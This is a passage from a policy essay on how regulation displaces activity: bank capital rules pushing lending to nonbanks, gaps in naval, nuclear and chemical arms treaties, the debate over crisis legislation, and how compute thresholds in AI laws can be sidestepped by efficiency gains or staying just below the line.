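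One study compared banks that held pieces of the same loan in the same year. The borrower and terms were identical for all of them, so the borrower's prospects can't explain why some banks sold and others didn't. Banks with less capital sold more. The effect was over four times as strong for loans that examiners had marked as troubled, which tie up more capital, as for sound ones. It disappeared for credit lines (promises to lend on demand), which nonbanks almost never buy. Nonbanks bought about 70% of the pieces of ordinary term loans that banks sold.

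The economists also measured the share of each loan that ended up with nonbanks, which averaged 23.1%. When the capital ratio of the banks in a syndicate was 2.1 percentage points (one standard deviation) lower, the nonbank share was 3.25 percentage points higher.

A bank with little capital may differ from other banks in ways that also make it sell loans, such as poor management. To get around this problem, Irani and colleagues used the version of Basel III that American regulators published in June 2012, which was stricter than the international text in ways banks had not expected. For example, the right to collect payments on other lenders' mortgages could now count for only 10% of a bank's common equity, down from 50%. Banks with a large mortgage-servicing business suddenly looked short of capital, for reasons unrelated to their corporate loans.

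Those banks sold more of their corporate loans in the next quarter. For each percentage point of capital that a bank was short, its chance of selling a given piece of a loan rose by about 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 2.5%. In syndicates that included a bank with a large mortgage-servicing business, the nonbank share rose by an extra 0.6 percentage points. These movements are small, but they cover only three months, and they are good evidence that the rule itself caused some lending to move.

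### Mortgages and personal loans

Shadow banks' share of new American mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, compared places where the local banks came under heavy regulatory pressure with places where they didn't. They examined four sources of pressure:

- higher capital requirements;
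- the new treatment of mortgage-servicing rights;
- lawsuits over mortgages;
- the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, whose banks moved to another supervisor.

In all four tests, banks withdrew more where the pressure was greater, and shadow banks filled only part of the gap, so the displacement ratio *d* was below 1. In the capital test, according to Seru, one of the economists on the team, banks in some counties had to build up more capital because they had started out weaker, and shadow banks gained most where bank capital grew most.

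The team then built a model of the mortgage market and used it to attribute roughly 60% of the growth to regulation and 30% to technology. An earlier version, which Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* reported, attributed up to 55% to regulation and 35% to technology. The exact split therefore depends on modelling choices, but regulation had the larger share in both versions.

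The post-crisis rules don't account for all of the 60%. The lawsuits concerned conduct before and during the crisis, so banks would have faced many of them even without new laws. Technology also worked differently from the loan example above, because online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than others, which their customers paid for convenience.

It is also unclear how much risk moved with the mortgages. Online lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee standard mortgages. Selling a loan to them passes on most of the risk of default. Much of the credit risk in these mortgages therefore ended up with companies that taxpayers had rescued in 2008. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022) later found, in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*, that shadow banks replace banks in loans that are easy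 to sell but struggle where the lender has to keep the loan on its own books. This limits how far mortgage lending can move.

Personal loans are a smaller example. In 2010, a new accounting standard forced banks to move more than $600 billion of assets from separate investment vehicles back onto their own books and hold capital against them. Some borrowers then turned to an online lender that bank capital rules did not cover. Seru cites a study by Tang, which found that applications to LendingClub rose by 25% in number and 39% in value in the counties with the most affected banks.

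### Movement inside banking groups

An American bank usually belongs to a holding company, which may also own brokers, consumer lenders and insurers. The group can therefore move risk out of its bank without losing business to a competitor. In a New York Fed staff report of May 2026, Cetorelli and Kundu studied what these groups did when the tighter Basel III requirements took effect in 2015.

The requirements applied to every group at once, so there were no unaffected groups to compare them with. The two economists instead relied on a historical accident, the difference in when each group's home state began admitting banks from other states. Each state made that decision itself until Congress opened interstate banking nationwide in 1994. Groups from states that opened early had more time to expand and acquire nonbank subsidiaries, and they still own more of them. For each year earlier that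 its home state opened, a group's banks built up 0.74 percentage points more capital above the regulatory minimum after 2015. Early and late states were typically seven years apart, which implies a difference of about 5 percentage points in that extra capital.

That capital came from the groups' own nonbank subsidiaries, which paid larger dividends to the parent company. The parent then put more money into the bank, but the capital of the group as a whole did not rise by as much as the bank's. Nonbank subsidiaries were a convenient source because they held a lot of capital for their size. The median one had 2% of its group's assets but 16% of its equity. With less capital left, the nonbanks moved out of businesses such as advisory work and into consumer lending.

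A parent may have to rescue a troubled nonbank subsidiary, which leaves less to support the bank. Cetorelli and Kundu simulated a 5% loss on the nonbanks' assets and assumed each parent would then restore its nonbanks' capital to 40% of assets. The average group would use 18% of its spare capital, and 4% of groups would use all of it. The expected cost of such rescues cancels about 8% of the gain in bank capital for a typical group and about 71% for the most exposed groups. The 40% target is demanding, since banks hold about 10%, and a parent might inject less or let the subsidiary fail. The improvement in bank safety therefore looks real for most groups.

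Albuquerque and colleagues looked at whether lending moves from bank to nonbank subsidiaries within the same banking group. They followed 963 groups from 27 countries between 2005 and 2023 and compared how each group's bank and nonbank subsidiaries lent to the same company in the same quarter. After a typical tightening of the rules in the group's home country, bank subsidiaries lent 1% less and nonbank subsidiaries lent 1% more. They calculate that the groups offset 57% of the contraction.

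The displacement ratio *d* is lower, at about 0.4. Nonbank subsidiaries make 28.4% of these groups' loans, so for every $1,000 the groups lend, the banks cut $7.16 and the nonbanks added $2.84. The 57% figure is higher because it assumes that without the reallocation the nonbanks would also have cut their lending by 1%. At this ratio, displaced loans would have to be 2.5 times as harmful as bank loans before the rule backfired, and Albuquerque and colleagues found little evidence that the nonbanks took more risk after a tightening. Their evidence of a shift to nonbanks comes mainly from American groups. The shift was much weaker in the euro area and absent in Britain.

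The size of the shift also depends on the type of rule. The 57% applies to stress tests, reserve requirements and limits on lending. When regulators raised capital requirements, nonbank subsidiaries cut their lending relative to the banks, probably because those requirements apply to the group as a whole. Cetorelli and Kundu, by contrast, found that nonbank subsidiaries expanded after a capital rule. But they saw the expansion in consumer lending, while the IMF paper covers only syndicated loans to companies, so both findings may be right.

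Groups also moved lending across borders. When the home country tightened its rules, they lent more through foreign banks and nonbanks, which those rules did not directly affect. They also used their domestic nonbanks to keep up lending at home. When a foreign country tightened its rules on a group's local bank, the group lent through nonbanks instead, both in that country and at home. Foreign nonbank subsidiaries make only a small share of the groups' loans, so much less lending moves through them than through domestic nonbanks.

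### How the risk returns to banks

Banks now finance many of the nonbanks that replaced them. According to Bowman, lending to nonbank financial firms has grown faster over the past decade than any other category of bank loan. The capital rules encourage this by treating a loan to a private credit fund more favourably than a loan to a creditworthy company.

Suppose a fund makes the $1 million loan from the earlier example with $300,000 from its investors and $700,000 borrowed from a bank. If the bank had lent the $700,000 directly to the company, it would have needed $70,000 of capital under a 10% requirement. If the rules assign a 20% weight (again an invented figure) to the bank's loan to the fund, the bank needs only $14,000.

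The lighter treatment has some justification, because much of the credit risk has left the banks. The fund has to repay the bank before its own investors, so the bank loses nothing until the loan has lost 30% of its value. *Transformed Intermediation* (Acharya, Cetorelli and Tuckman, 2026) describes this as a general pattern in which banks hold the senior claims and nonbanks hold the junior ones.

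In its place, banks have taken on more liquidity risk, which is the risk of having to find a lot of cash at short notice. Banks give nonbanks credit lines as well as ordinary loans. A fund draws on its credit line when its investors want their money back or when it can't borrow elsewhere, and in a panic many funds do so at once. Acharya and colleagues show that shocks to nonbanks spill over to the banks that provide their credit lines, especially in times of stress. Goodhart's boundary problem predicts a rush back to the protected firms in a panic, and nonbanks can join that rush by drawing on their credit lines.

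For this reason, Acharya et al. (2024) describe a transformation of both banks' and nonbanks' businesses, and reject the idea that lending migrated from one to the other. The distinction matters for measurement. In the example, the fund reports a $1 million asset and the bank reports a $700,000 asset, so nonbanks appear to have taken over the whole loan even though the bank still supplies most of the money.

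Irani and colleagues found that in the 2008 crisis, loans with more nonbank funding beforehand were harder to renew, and companies did not make up the loss with other syndicated loans. Those loans also fell further in price. A nonbank share one standard deviation higher accounted for 19% of the average price fall that year. The damage was worst where the nonbanks' own funding was unstable, as with hedge funds and broker-dealers. That suggests *h*, the relative harm of a displaced loan, is above 1 for those lenders, though the economists say they can't tell from their evidence whether nonbank lending is harmful overall.

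Today's private credit funds may be sturdier, because many lend money that institutional investors have agreed to lock up for years. Business development companies are more exposed, since some let investors withdraw a limited amount at regular intervals. They faced a wave of withdrawals after losses in private credit, and banks kept lending to them throughout. Bowman considers these bank loans well secured and thinks only abnormally high losses would endanger the banks, but she admits that supervisors have poor data. Banks report loans to private credit funds under a code that also covers hedge funds, private equity funds and several other kinds of vehicle, so the Federal Reserve plans to require more detail from the largest banks.

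### The decline that began before the crisis

Banks' share of lending had been falling since the 1970s, long before Basel III. In the syndicated loan market, nonbanks held about 20% of term loans in 1993 and 70% in 2014. Their share rose especially fast between 2002 and 2006, and post-crisis rules can't explain that part of the increase.

Securitisation explains much of the shift to shadow banking. A firm pools its loans and sells investors claims on the pool, so it can lend without taking deposits or keeping the loans. Pools of corporate loans, known as collateralised loan obligations, appeared in the late 1990s and by 2002 were the largest nonbank holders of syndicated loans. Technology also helped, because software can now assess borrowers whom a bank officer once had to meet in person.

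Banks had other reasons to build their own nonbank businesses. Researchers at the New York Fed, writing on its blog Liberty Street Economics, trace how the typical American bank grew into a conglomerate over five decades and argue that an important motive was to manage its need for cash. Deregulation also contributed, because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 let banking groups expand into investment banking and other activities.

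This explanation partly overlaps with the regulatory one, because capital requirements existed long before Basel III. Some early securitisation was a way to avoid them, and the link Irani and colleagues found between low capital and loan sales comes from data that start in 2002. The older decline may therefore include a good deal of lending that older rules displaced. If so, capital requirements push lending out of banks in calm times too, and the post-crisis reforms strengthened an existing pressure.

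In mortgages, the crisis looks more like a turning point. Seru notes that shadow banks grew during the housing boom of 2001–06 but calls their growth in the following decade unprecedented.

### How much of the shift the rules explain

The mortgage study is the only one of these that estimates how much of the growth was due to regulation. Its 60% figure includes the effect of the lawsuits, so the new rules and changes in supervision probably account for about half of the growth in shadow banks' mortgage share between 2007 and 2015.

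Figures from Irani and colleagues allow a rough estimate for syndicated loans. The American version of Basel III left the average bank in their sample with a capital shortfall of about 3 percentage points. Their main estimate links each point of shortfall to about 1.5 points of extra nonbank share, so the total effect would be about 5 points. A variant that gives more weight to the banks with the largest pieces of each loan raises it to about 14 points. The nonbank share rose by 50 points between 1993 and 2014, so Basel III might explain between a tenth and three tenths of that rise, and a larger part of any rise after 2010.

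This calculation may well be too low. It relies on differences between banks in the same year, when a bank short of capital could sell loans to one with plenty. A rule that tightens requirements for every bank at once leaves fewer banks able to buy, so more of the loans should go to nonbanks. The calculation also leaves out stress tests and the 2013 guidance.

Bowman does not estimate how much of the fall from 48% to 29% the rules caused. Elsewhere, in *Supervision and regulation*, she describes only "part of this growth" in nonbank lending as a shift away from regulated banks, which is easier to defend than her remark that there is no mystery. The rules probably explain less than half of the long-run shift in corporate lending, and only a small part of the growth in the FSB's worldwide total, which consists largely of investment funds, pensions and insurance.

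## Does haste cause the gaps?

The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, and the bank rules written after 2008 did not cover most nonbank lenders. Governments made both under the pressure of an emergency, so haste is the obvious explanation for the gaps.

The haste hypothesis is that negotiators who must finish quickly cover only the form of the hazard that is visible, measurable and uncontroversial, and that the same people would have covered more with more time. Without the second claim, the hypothesis explains very little, because slow agreements also tend to cover only the visible and measurable part of a hazard.

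Causes other than haste could leave the same gap in an agreement. If the parties disagreed about verification, the gap should stay open until somebody finds a mutually acceptable way to check the omitted activity. If one party wanted to keep that activity, the records should contain a proposal to cover it and a refusal. If nobody foresaw the technology, the records should contain no such proposal. If haste was the cause, we should find that negotiators never reached some questions or put them off for lack of time, and that the gap was fairly easy to close once the time pressure eased.

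### Twelve weeks in Washington

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships that none of them could comfortably afford. The American government invited the main naval powers to a conference, which ran from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). The conference produced the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty also capped aircraft carriers.

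For cruisers, the treaty limited each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. It set no limit on the size or number of destroyers and submarines. The cruiser limits led navies to race to build ships at or near the permitted maximum. British yards alone built thirteen of the County class, two of them for Australia. Navies would have built some new cruisers anyway to replace old ones, but the size of the new ships followed the treaty closely.

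This looks like a good case for the haste hypothesis, and Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, wanted speed. In his opening speech, printed in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, he declined to wait for disputes in the Far East to be settled. He recommended starting with whatever the powers could most readily agree on, because each agreement would make the next one easier. He was impatient because the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had also discussed arms limits, but had produced only resolutions calling for further study.

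But the same speech shows that nobody had forgotten the smaller ships. Hughes proposed measuring a navy's strength by its capital-ship tonnage and allowing smaller warships in proportion. That measure depended on the allowance, because capital-ship tonnage can represent the strength of a whole navy only if the other ships stay in proportion.

The conference discussed the smaller ships but failed to agree. The American plan allotted 90,000 tons of submarines each to the United States and Britain and 54,000 to Japan, and later added 31,500 each for France and Italy, according to figures an Admiralty minister gave Parliament (Hansard, *Great Powers Submarine Tonnage*). Britain wanted to abolish submarines. The Americans then offered to lower the figure for themselves and Britain to 60,000 tons, but the French cabinet would not accept less than 90,000, nearly three times its original allotment.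 The British answered that they could not limit cruisers and destroyers while other countries kept submarines. During the war, nine or ten German submarines at a time had tied down about 3,000 British anti-submarine craft.

The gap therefore came from what France and Britain wanted. Verification was a lesser problem, since a navy can't easily hide a new cruiser, although several navies understated the weight of theirs. Lack of foresight didn't cause the gap either. Delegates even discussed aircraft, which some already expected to threaten the battleship, but they could not find a workable way to limit them.

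More time did not help much either. The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to limit the smaller ships, and failed after six weeks. In London in 1930, they agreed to cap heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019) attributes this success to a determination not to repeat Geneva and to the collapse of the world economy, which strained government budgets. If that is right, an emergency helped to close the gap. The London treaty also limited the total tonnage of light cruisers, which it defined by their smaller guns, but a single light cruiser could still weigh 10,000 tons. The American navy responded by building ships like the USS *Brooklyn*, a light cruiser of about that size with fifteen 6-inch guns.

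### Missiles and warheads in SALT I

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. On 26 May 1972 they produced a treaty on anti-missile defences and a five-year "interim agreement" on offensive missiles. The talks took two and a half years, which is quick for arms control but not by other standards. The interim agreement took about a year, because the two governments decided in May 1971 to settle for a temporary freeze on offensive weapons.

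It froze launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that missiles are fired from. The United States had 1,054 on land and could have up to 710 at sea, while the Soviet Union had about 1,600 and could have up to 950. To reach the sea limits, each side had to retire some older launchers. The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, just as both countries were learning to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target.

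Before the change, the United States had 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 submarine missiles, which could strike 1,710 separate targets. It replaced 550 of the land-based missiles with a model that carried three warheads, and 496 of the submarine missiles with one that carried about ten.

| American missiles | Launchers | Warheads each | Separate targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based, new model | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
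| Land-based, others | 504 | 1 | 504 |
| Submarine, new model | 496 | about 10 | about 4,960 |
| Submarine, others | 160 | 1* | 160 |
| Total | 1,710 | | about 7,270 |

*Some carried three warheads, but all three fell around the same target.

The number of targets more than quadrupled without any new launchers. Little of this was displacement in the strict sense, because the Americans had planned the new missiles in the 1960s and started to install them in 1970. The agreement did not limit the build-up, but it probably did not cause it either.

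Haste is a poor explanation, because both sides had proposed limits on multiple warheads two years before they signed. In the spring of 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, but only with on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union had always refused. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on producing and deploying them that still allowed tests. The United States had already tested its system and the Soviet Union had not, so this would have let Soviet engineers catch up. Probably neither government expected the other to accept.

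Verification problems and American interests both contributed to the gap, and it is hard to separate them. Satellites could be used to count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. The American government also had little wish to give up a technology in which it was ahead. Henry Kissinger, who directed the American side from the White House, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world in which both sides had missiles with multiple warheads. That is some evidence of poor deliberation, although he had plenty of time in those years.

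The two countries limited the total number of warheads nineteen years later, in the START treaty of 1991. By then the Soviet Union had accepted on-site inspection, so inspectors could count the warheads on a missile.

### Twelve years on chemical weapons

If haste causes gaps, slow treaties should have fewer. The Chemical Weapons Convention was a very slow one. Diplomats in Geneva began discussing a ban in the late 1960s, a working group started work on it in 1980, and negotiators finished the text in September 1992. The convention came into force in April 1997.

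The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban is very broad. It treats any toxic chemical, whatever its origin, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in a type and quantity that fits that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The ban doesn't depend on a list of chemicals, so a newly invented poison is illegal as a weapon from the day somebody makes it for that use.

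The convention also has three lists of named chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments have to declare and what inspectors routinely visit. A chemical outside the schedules is still illegal as a weapon, but governments don't have to report it in the same way. The treaty therefore uses a proxy for reporting and routine inspection, but not for the ban itself.

In March 2018 attackers used a nerve agent that was not on the lists against a former Russian intelligence officer in Salisbury, England. The attack was a clear breach of the general ban. The parties nevertheless extended the lists for the first time in November 2019, after proposals from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and a separate one from Russia. The strictest list grew from 12 entries to 16.

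This omission occurred despite twelve years of negotiation, and neither ignorance nor lack of time explains how long it lasted. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, revealed the existence of new agents in September 1992, the same month negotiators finished the text. If his account is right, one of the countries in the talks had known about them all along. The parties then took 27 years to change the lists, and did so only after an attack.

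Other treaties suggest that broad definitions don't take long to write, so the length of the chemical talks doesn't seem to support the haste hypothesis. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas in war, came out of a conference of about six weeks and covered "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a general purpose criterion much like the chemical one, and negotiators completed it in under three years. Neither treaty set up any inspections. The chemical talks took so long mostly because negotiators had to work out how to check compliance inside private factories, and inspectors need lists because they can't check intentions directly.

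The long negotiation also left a deliberate exemption. The convention permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", wording that governments could accept despite disagreeing about what it covered. They still disagreed about its limits in 2021, when a majority voted that it did not cover certain incapacitating agents in aerosol form.

### The cases side by side

The table covers these three agreements and the 1963 test ban. Its last column shows the first later agreement that covered each one's main gap, and how many years that took.

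| Agreement | Negotiation | Length | What it limited | What it left open | Later agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Nov 1921 – Feb 1922 | 12 weeks | Capital ships: 525,000 tons for each of the two largest navies | Number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | London, 1930 (8 years) |
| Partial test ban | Oct 1958 – July 1963, with breaks | 4 years 9 months; last round 10 days | Tests in three environments | Underground tests | CTBT, 1996, not in force (33 years) |
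| SALT I interim agreement | Nov 1969 – May 1972 | 2 years 6 months | Launchers: 1,710 American and about 2,360 Soviet at most* | Warheads per missile | START, 1991 (19 years) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 – Sept 1992 | 12 years | Any toxic chemical meant as a weapon | Routine checks on unlisted agents | New list entries, 2019 (27 years) |

*These totals allow for the older launchers that each side had to retire.

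The agreement negotiated fastest was also repaired fastest, although four cases are too few to show that this is more than chance. They do cast doubt on the idea that longer talks reliably close gaps. The comparison also leaves out slow negotiations that failed completely, such as the Hague conferences, and including them would make slow negotiation look worse.

### The Moscow deal and the rules after 2008

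The 1963 negotiators needed only ten days in Moscow, but they inherited almost five years of talks, an unsettled dispute over inspections and an underground exemption that officials had been discussing since 1959. The Arms Control Association thinks the leaders would probably have signed a treaty at a Paris summit in May 1960, based on an American plan that exempted only small underground explosions. But the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and the summit collapsed. The emergency therefore helped to prevent an agreement with a narrower gap than the one governments accepted three years later.

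Haste may have had a smaller effect in Moscow. When the full ban failed again, the negotiators returned to the simplest proposal, which exempted every underground test. With a few more weeks, they might have revived the size limit from the 1960 plan, but that would also have been hard to verify, as the 150-kiloton limit later was.

The gaps in the financial rules made after 2008 had more to do with who wrote the rules than with how quickly they wrote them. Bank regulators wrote Basel III, and their powers are mostly limited to banks. Another five years of meetings would not have given them authority over private credit funds.

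Haste explains the American case even less well, because a hurried law covered part of the gap, which reopened later when there was no rush. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. The act let a new council of regulators place a large nonbank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's failure might threaten the financial system. The council chose AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife, but by October 2018 none of them was still under this supervision. A court had overturned the decision on MetLife, and the council had released the others, including GE Capital after it sold off most of its business.

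### Romano and Coffee

Two law professors have argued for years about whether a crisis is a good time to legislate. Roberta Romano argues against it in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*. After a crash, she says, legislators who want to be re-elected have to be seen acting before anyone understands what went wrong, so they turn to proposals already drafted for another purpose. Her example is a section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at large companies. The section required auditors to report on a company's internal controls. Congress took the idea from a 1991 law on banks, and according to Romano nobody analysed whether it suited public companies of every size.

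Mistakes then persist because American law is hard to change. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from that requirement. Romano therefore wants crisis laws to expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them. A panel of independent experts would first review each law against criteria written into it, and Congress would have to vote on the panel's recommendation. She also wants regulators to be able to grant waivers and run small experiments.

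John Coffee argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that a legislature that waits for calm before passing reforms will usually do nothing. Investors are numerous and scattered, so a smaller and better-funded industry normally has more influence over the law. A crisis interrupts this because it gives ambitious politicians a reason to organise the public. When attention fades, the industry recovers its influence, regulators weaken the rules as they implement them, and eventually the legislature cuts them back. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He thinks an expiry date would give the industry an opportunity to kill the law.

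Six years later, Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, found that the cycle had sped up. Regulators had drafted elaborate rules on bankers' incentive pay but never adopted them. Banks were trading swaps, a kind of derivative, through foreign subsidiaries, and the American regulator considered these trades outside its jurisdiction as long as the American parent did not guarantee them. This gap depended on how the regulator interpreted its powers after the emergency had passed. Europe moved more slowly than the United States and had not reversed its reforms, though Coffee concedes that Europe had arguably done less to begin with.

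Romano replies that the public side is less helpless than this suggests. Labour unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers are organised and well funded, and they lobby in calm years too, while businesses often disagree among themselves. She also accuses Coffee of inconsistency, because he says both that agencies correct the flaws in crisis laws over time and that industry pressure leads the same agencies to gut those laws. If industry dominates the agencies, a public review in Congress ought to be harder for it to control. Coffee objects that she has no evidence that expiry dates work. She cites the experience of American states, 35 of which adopted such reviews in the 1970s, but admits the research is limited and mostly qualitative.

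The inconsistency is less serious than Romano suggests, because an agency under industry pressure would remove good rules as well as bad ones. Her point about organised groups is stronger, though it describes corporate governance better than systemic risk. Coffee observes that even investors' usual representatives may side with the banks on systemic risk, because tighter rules can mean less lending.

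### What their evidence implies about gaps

Their dispute is only partly about gaps. Romano mostly complains that hurried laws cover too much. Coffee agrees that this happens, and thinks Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold for closer regulation of banks was probably too low. Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018, which he thinks may be too high. On this evidence, haste leads to badly fitted rules, which can be too broad as easily as too narrow.

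Romano's best example of an omission from Dodd-Frank also suggests a cause other than haste. The act did not reform Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, although they were at the centre of the crisis. She quotes a book that describes them as too influential and well connected to regulate. Coffee gives a similar explanation, that most of Congress wanted mortgages to stay easy to get.

She also draws a comparison with Basel II that counts against the haste hypothesis. Basel II, the version of the bank capital rules in place before the crisis, took from 1998 to 2004. Experts wrote it, no banking crisis in their own countries had forced them to start, and the press mostly ignored them. She thinks it still failed badly, partly because it encouraged banks everywhere to take on large amounts of mortgage assets. She blames political bargaining and how hard it is to predict banks' responses to a rule. An earlier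 bargain over what counts as capital gave Japan, the United States and the Europeans one favoured asset each, and Basel III still included all three, each with a 10% limit.

*Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024) examines whether major laws wait for crises, using 25 important American banking laws from 1927 to 2010. Ten passed during one of three financial crises or within two years of its end. These periods cover 21 of the 84 years, so an important law passed about every two years during them and every four years otherwise. The crisis laws contained more regulation and led to more of it, although one of the three crises had much less effect than the others. Romano adds that more regulation is not necessarily bad policy.

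Fifteen of the 25 laws passed in calmer times, which weakens the claim that only a crisis makes reform possible. *Financial Crises and Legislation* (Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge, 2022) ranked laws by how often later texts cite them, and found that the crisis pattern fits securities law well but banking law much less well. Romano considers their list of laws unsuitable for testing her theory. Neither study measures how much activity a law left uncovered, so neither can show that crisis laws have larger gaps.

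A crisis might cause gaps for reasons other than haste. Paul Mahoney argues in his book *Wasting a Crisis* that politicians and regulators try to avoid blame after a financial crisis, so they ignore any cause that involves their own decisions. According to the University of Virginia, where he was dean of the law school, he considers this a bad time to overhaul the rules. If he is right, the people who write the law will leave out whatever they were responsible for, however long they take.

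### How much haste explains

Haste probably explains a small part of these gaps. In the Washington, Moscow and SALT I negotiations, someone proposed covering the main activity that was left out. The proposals failed because a government wanted to keep the activity or because the parties could not agree on how to check it. The gap after 2008 resulted from who had authority to make the rules and from later decisions to use that authority sparingly. The chemical lists come closest to a case of unforeseen technology, though one government probably knew about the technology.

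This may understate the effect of haste, because historians can attribute almost any rejected proposal to interests. They can't show that another six months of bargaining would have failed to persuade France to accept fewer submarines. Haste also seems to influence which fallback option negotiators choose and where they set numerical limits. Those details can matter a good deal, as the 10,000-ton limit on cruisers shows, though that limit also suited Britain, whose largest cruisers were already just below it.

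Postponing an agreement to make it more complete is therefore worthwhile only if the delay changes what the parties want or what they can check. That happened for warheads between 1972 and 1991, when the Soviet Union came to accept inspectors, but not for cruisers between 1922 and 1927.

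## How could a limit on training compute be sidestepped?

SALT I limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads. Lawmakers who want to oversee powerful AI models have chosen the FLOP a developer uses to train a model, which can also be counted.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, but a developer knows in advance how much computation it plans to use, because it has to reserve and pay for the chips. The research institute Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind staff, points out that companies roughly fix this amount before training starts, that auditors can check it afterwards, and that it can be used to compare companies.

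Training compute also correlates with a model's ability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and the computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) used to build it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call these laws the bedrock of compute thresholds.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, comes close to specifying a good proxy. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and aim for ones that are simple, that developers can apply before they start training, and that outsiders can verify (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). Training compute is simple and known in advance, but outsiders can't easily verify it because the leading developers usually keep their figures secret.

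| Rule | Threshold | What it requires above the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Evaluations, risk mitigation, incident tracking, cybersecurity | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports, and more from developers with over $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Safety frameworks and incident reports from large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
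| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the California and New York laws.

The European threshold is more flexible than California's. A model that crosses it is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but the developer can try to rebut that. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the figure as technology improves. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new figure, and the legislature has to pass it.

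At the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP and no known model exceeded 10^26.

### A model just below the line

The training compute of a typical language model is roughly six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process it and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

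Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Its training compute is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The model's training compute is 4% below 10^26 operations, so it is not a frontier model under California's definition. It is nearly ten times the EU's threshold. Training on another two trillion tokens would raise the total to 1.01 × 10^26 and bring the model under California's definition, though users would hardly notice the difference.

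Any size threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it, as Brunnermeier and colleagues predicted for hedge funds. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, likewise argues that the EU's threshold encourages developers to get models under it without necessarily making them less dangerous.

But a developer can also fall below the threshold without trying to. Better data and training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can match the example model after two years with 9.6 × 10^25 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold would then be more than nine times too high to cover the new model, and even the EU's would barely cover it.

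The result depends heavily on the pace of improvement. The table gives the compute needed to match the example model, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Efficiency | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 16 months | 9.6 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 53 months |
| Triples every year | 9.6 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 25 months |
| Grows tenfold every year | 9.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 12 months |

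The 16-month figure comes from the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which supports SB 53's narrow scope but predicts that the legislature will have to update the threshold repeatedly. That estimate is older and probably too slow for 2026. The tenfold row is hypothetical and shows the effect of a much faster pace.

The last column also shows how much longer a lower threshold would cover this level of ability. Cutting California's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would add about two years at the middle pace and one year at the fastest.

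A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper and investment grows, more developers can afford a training run above any given figure. The law firm Orrick calls this possibility "scope creep" in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Both effects can happen together, so the law could cover more developers each year while also missing more of the models it was meant to catch.

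### Building on an existing model

These efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to train a model from scratch. Developers can reduce it further by starting from an existing model. How much of the compute used to train that model counts toward the limit depends on how officials define a training run.

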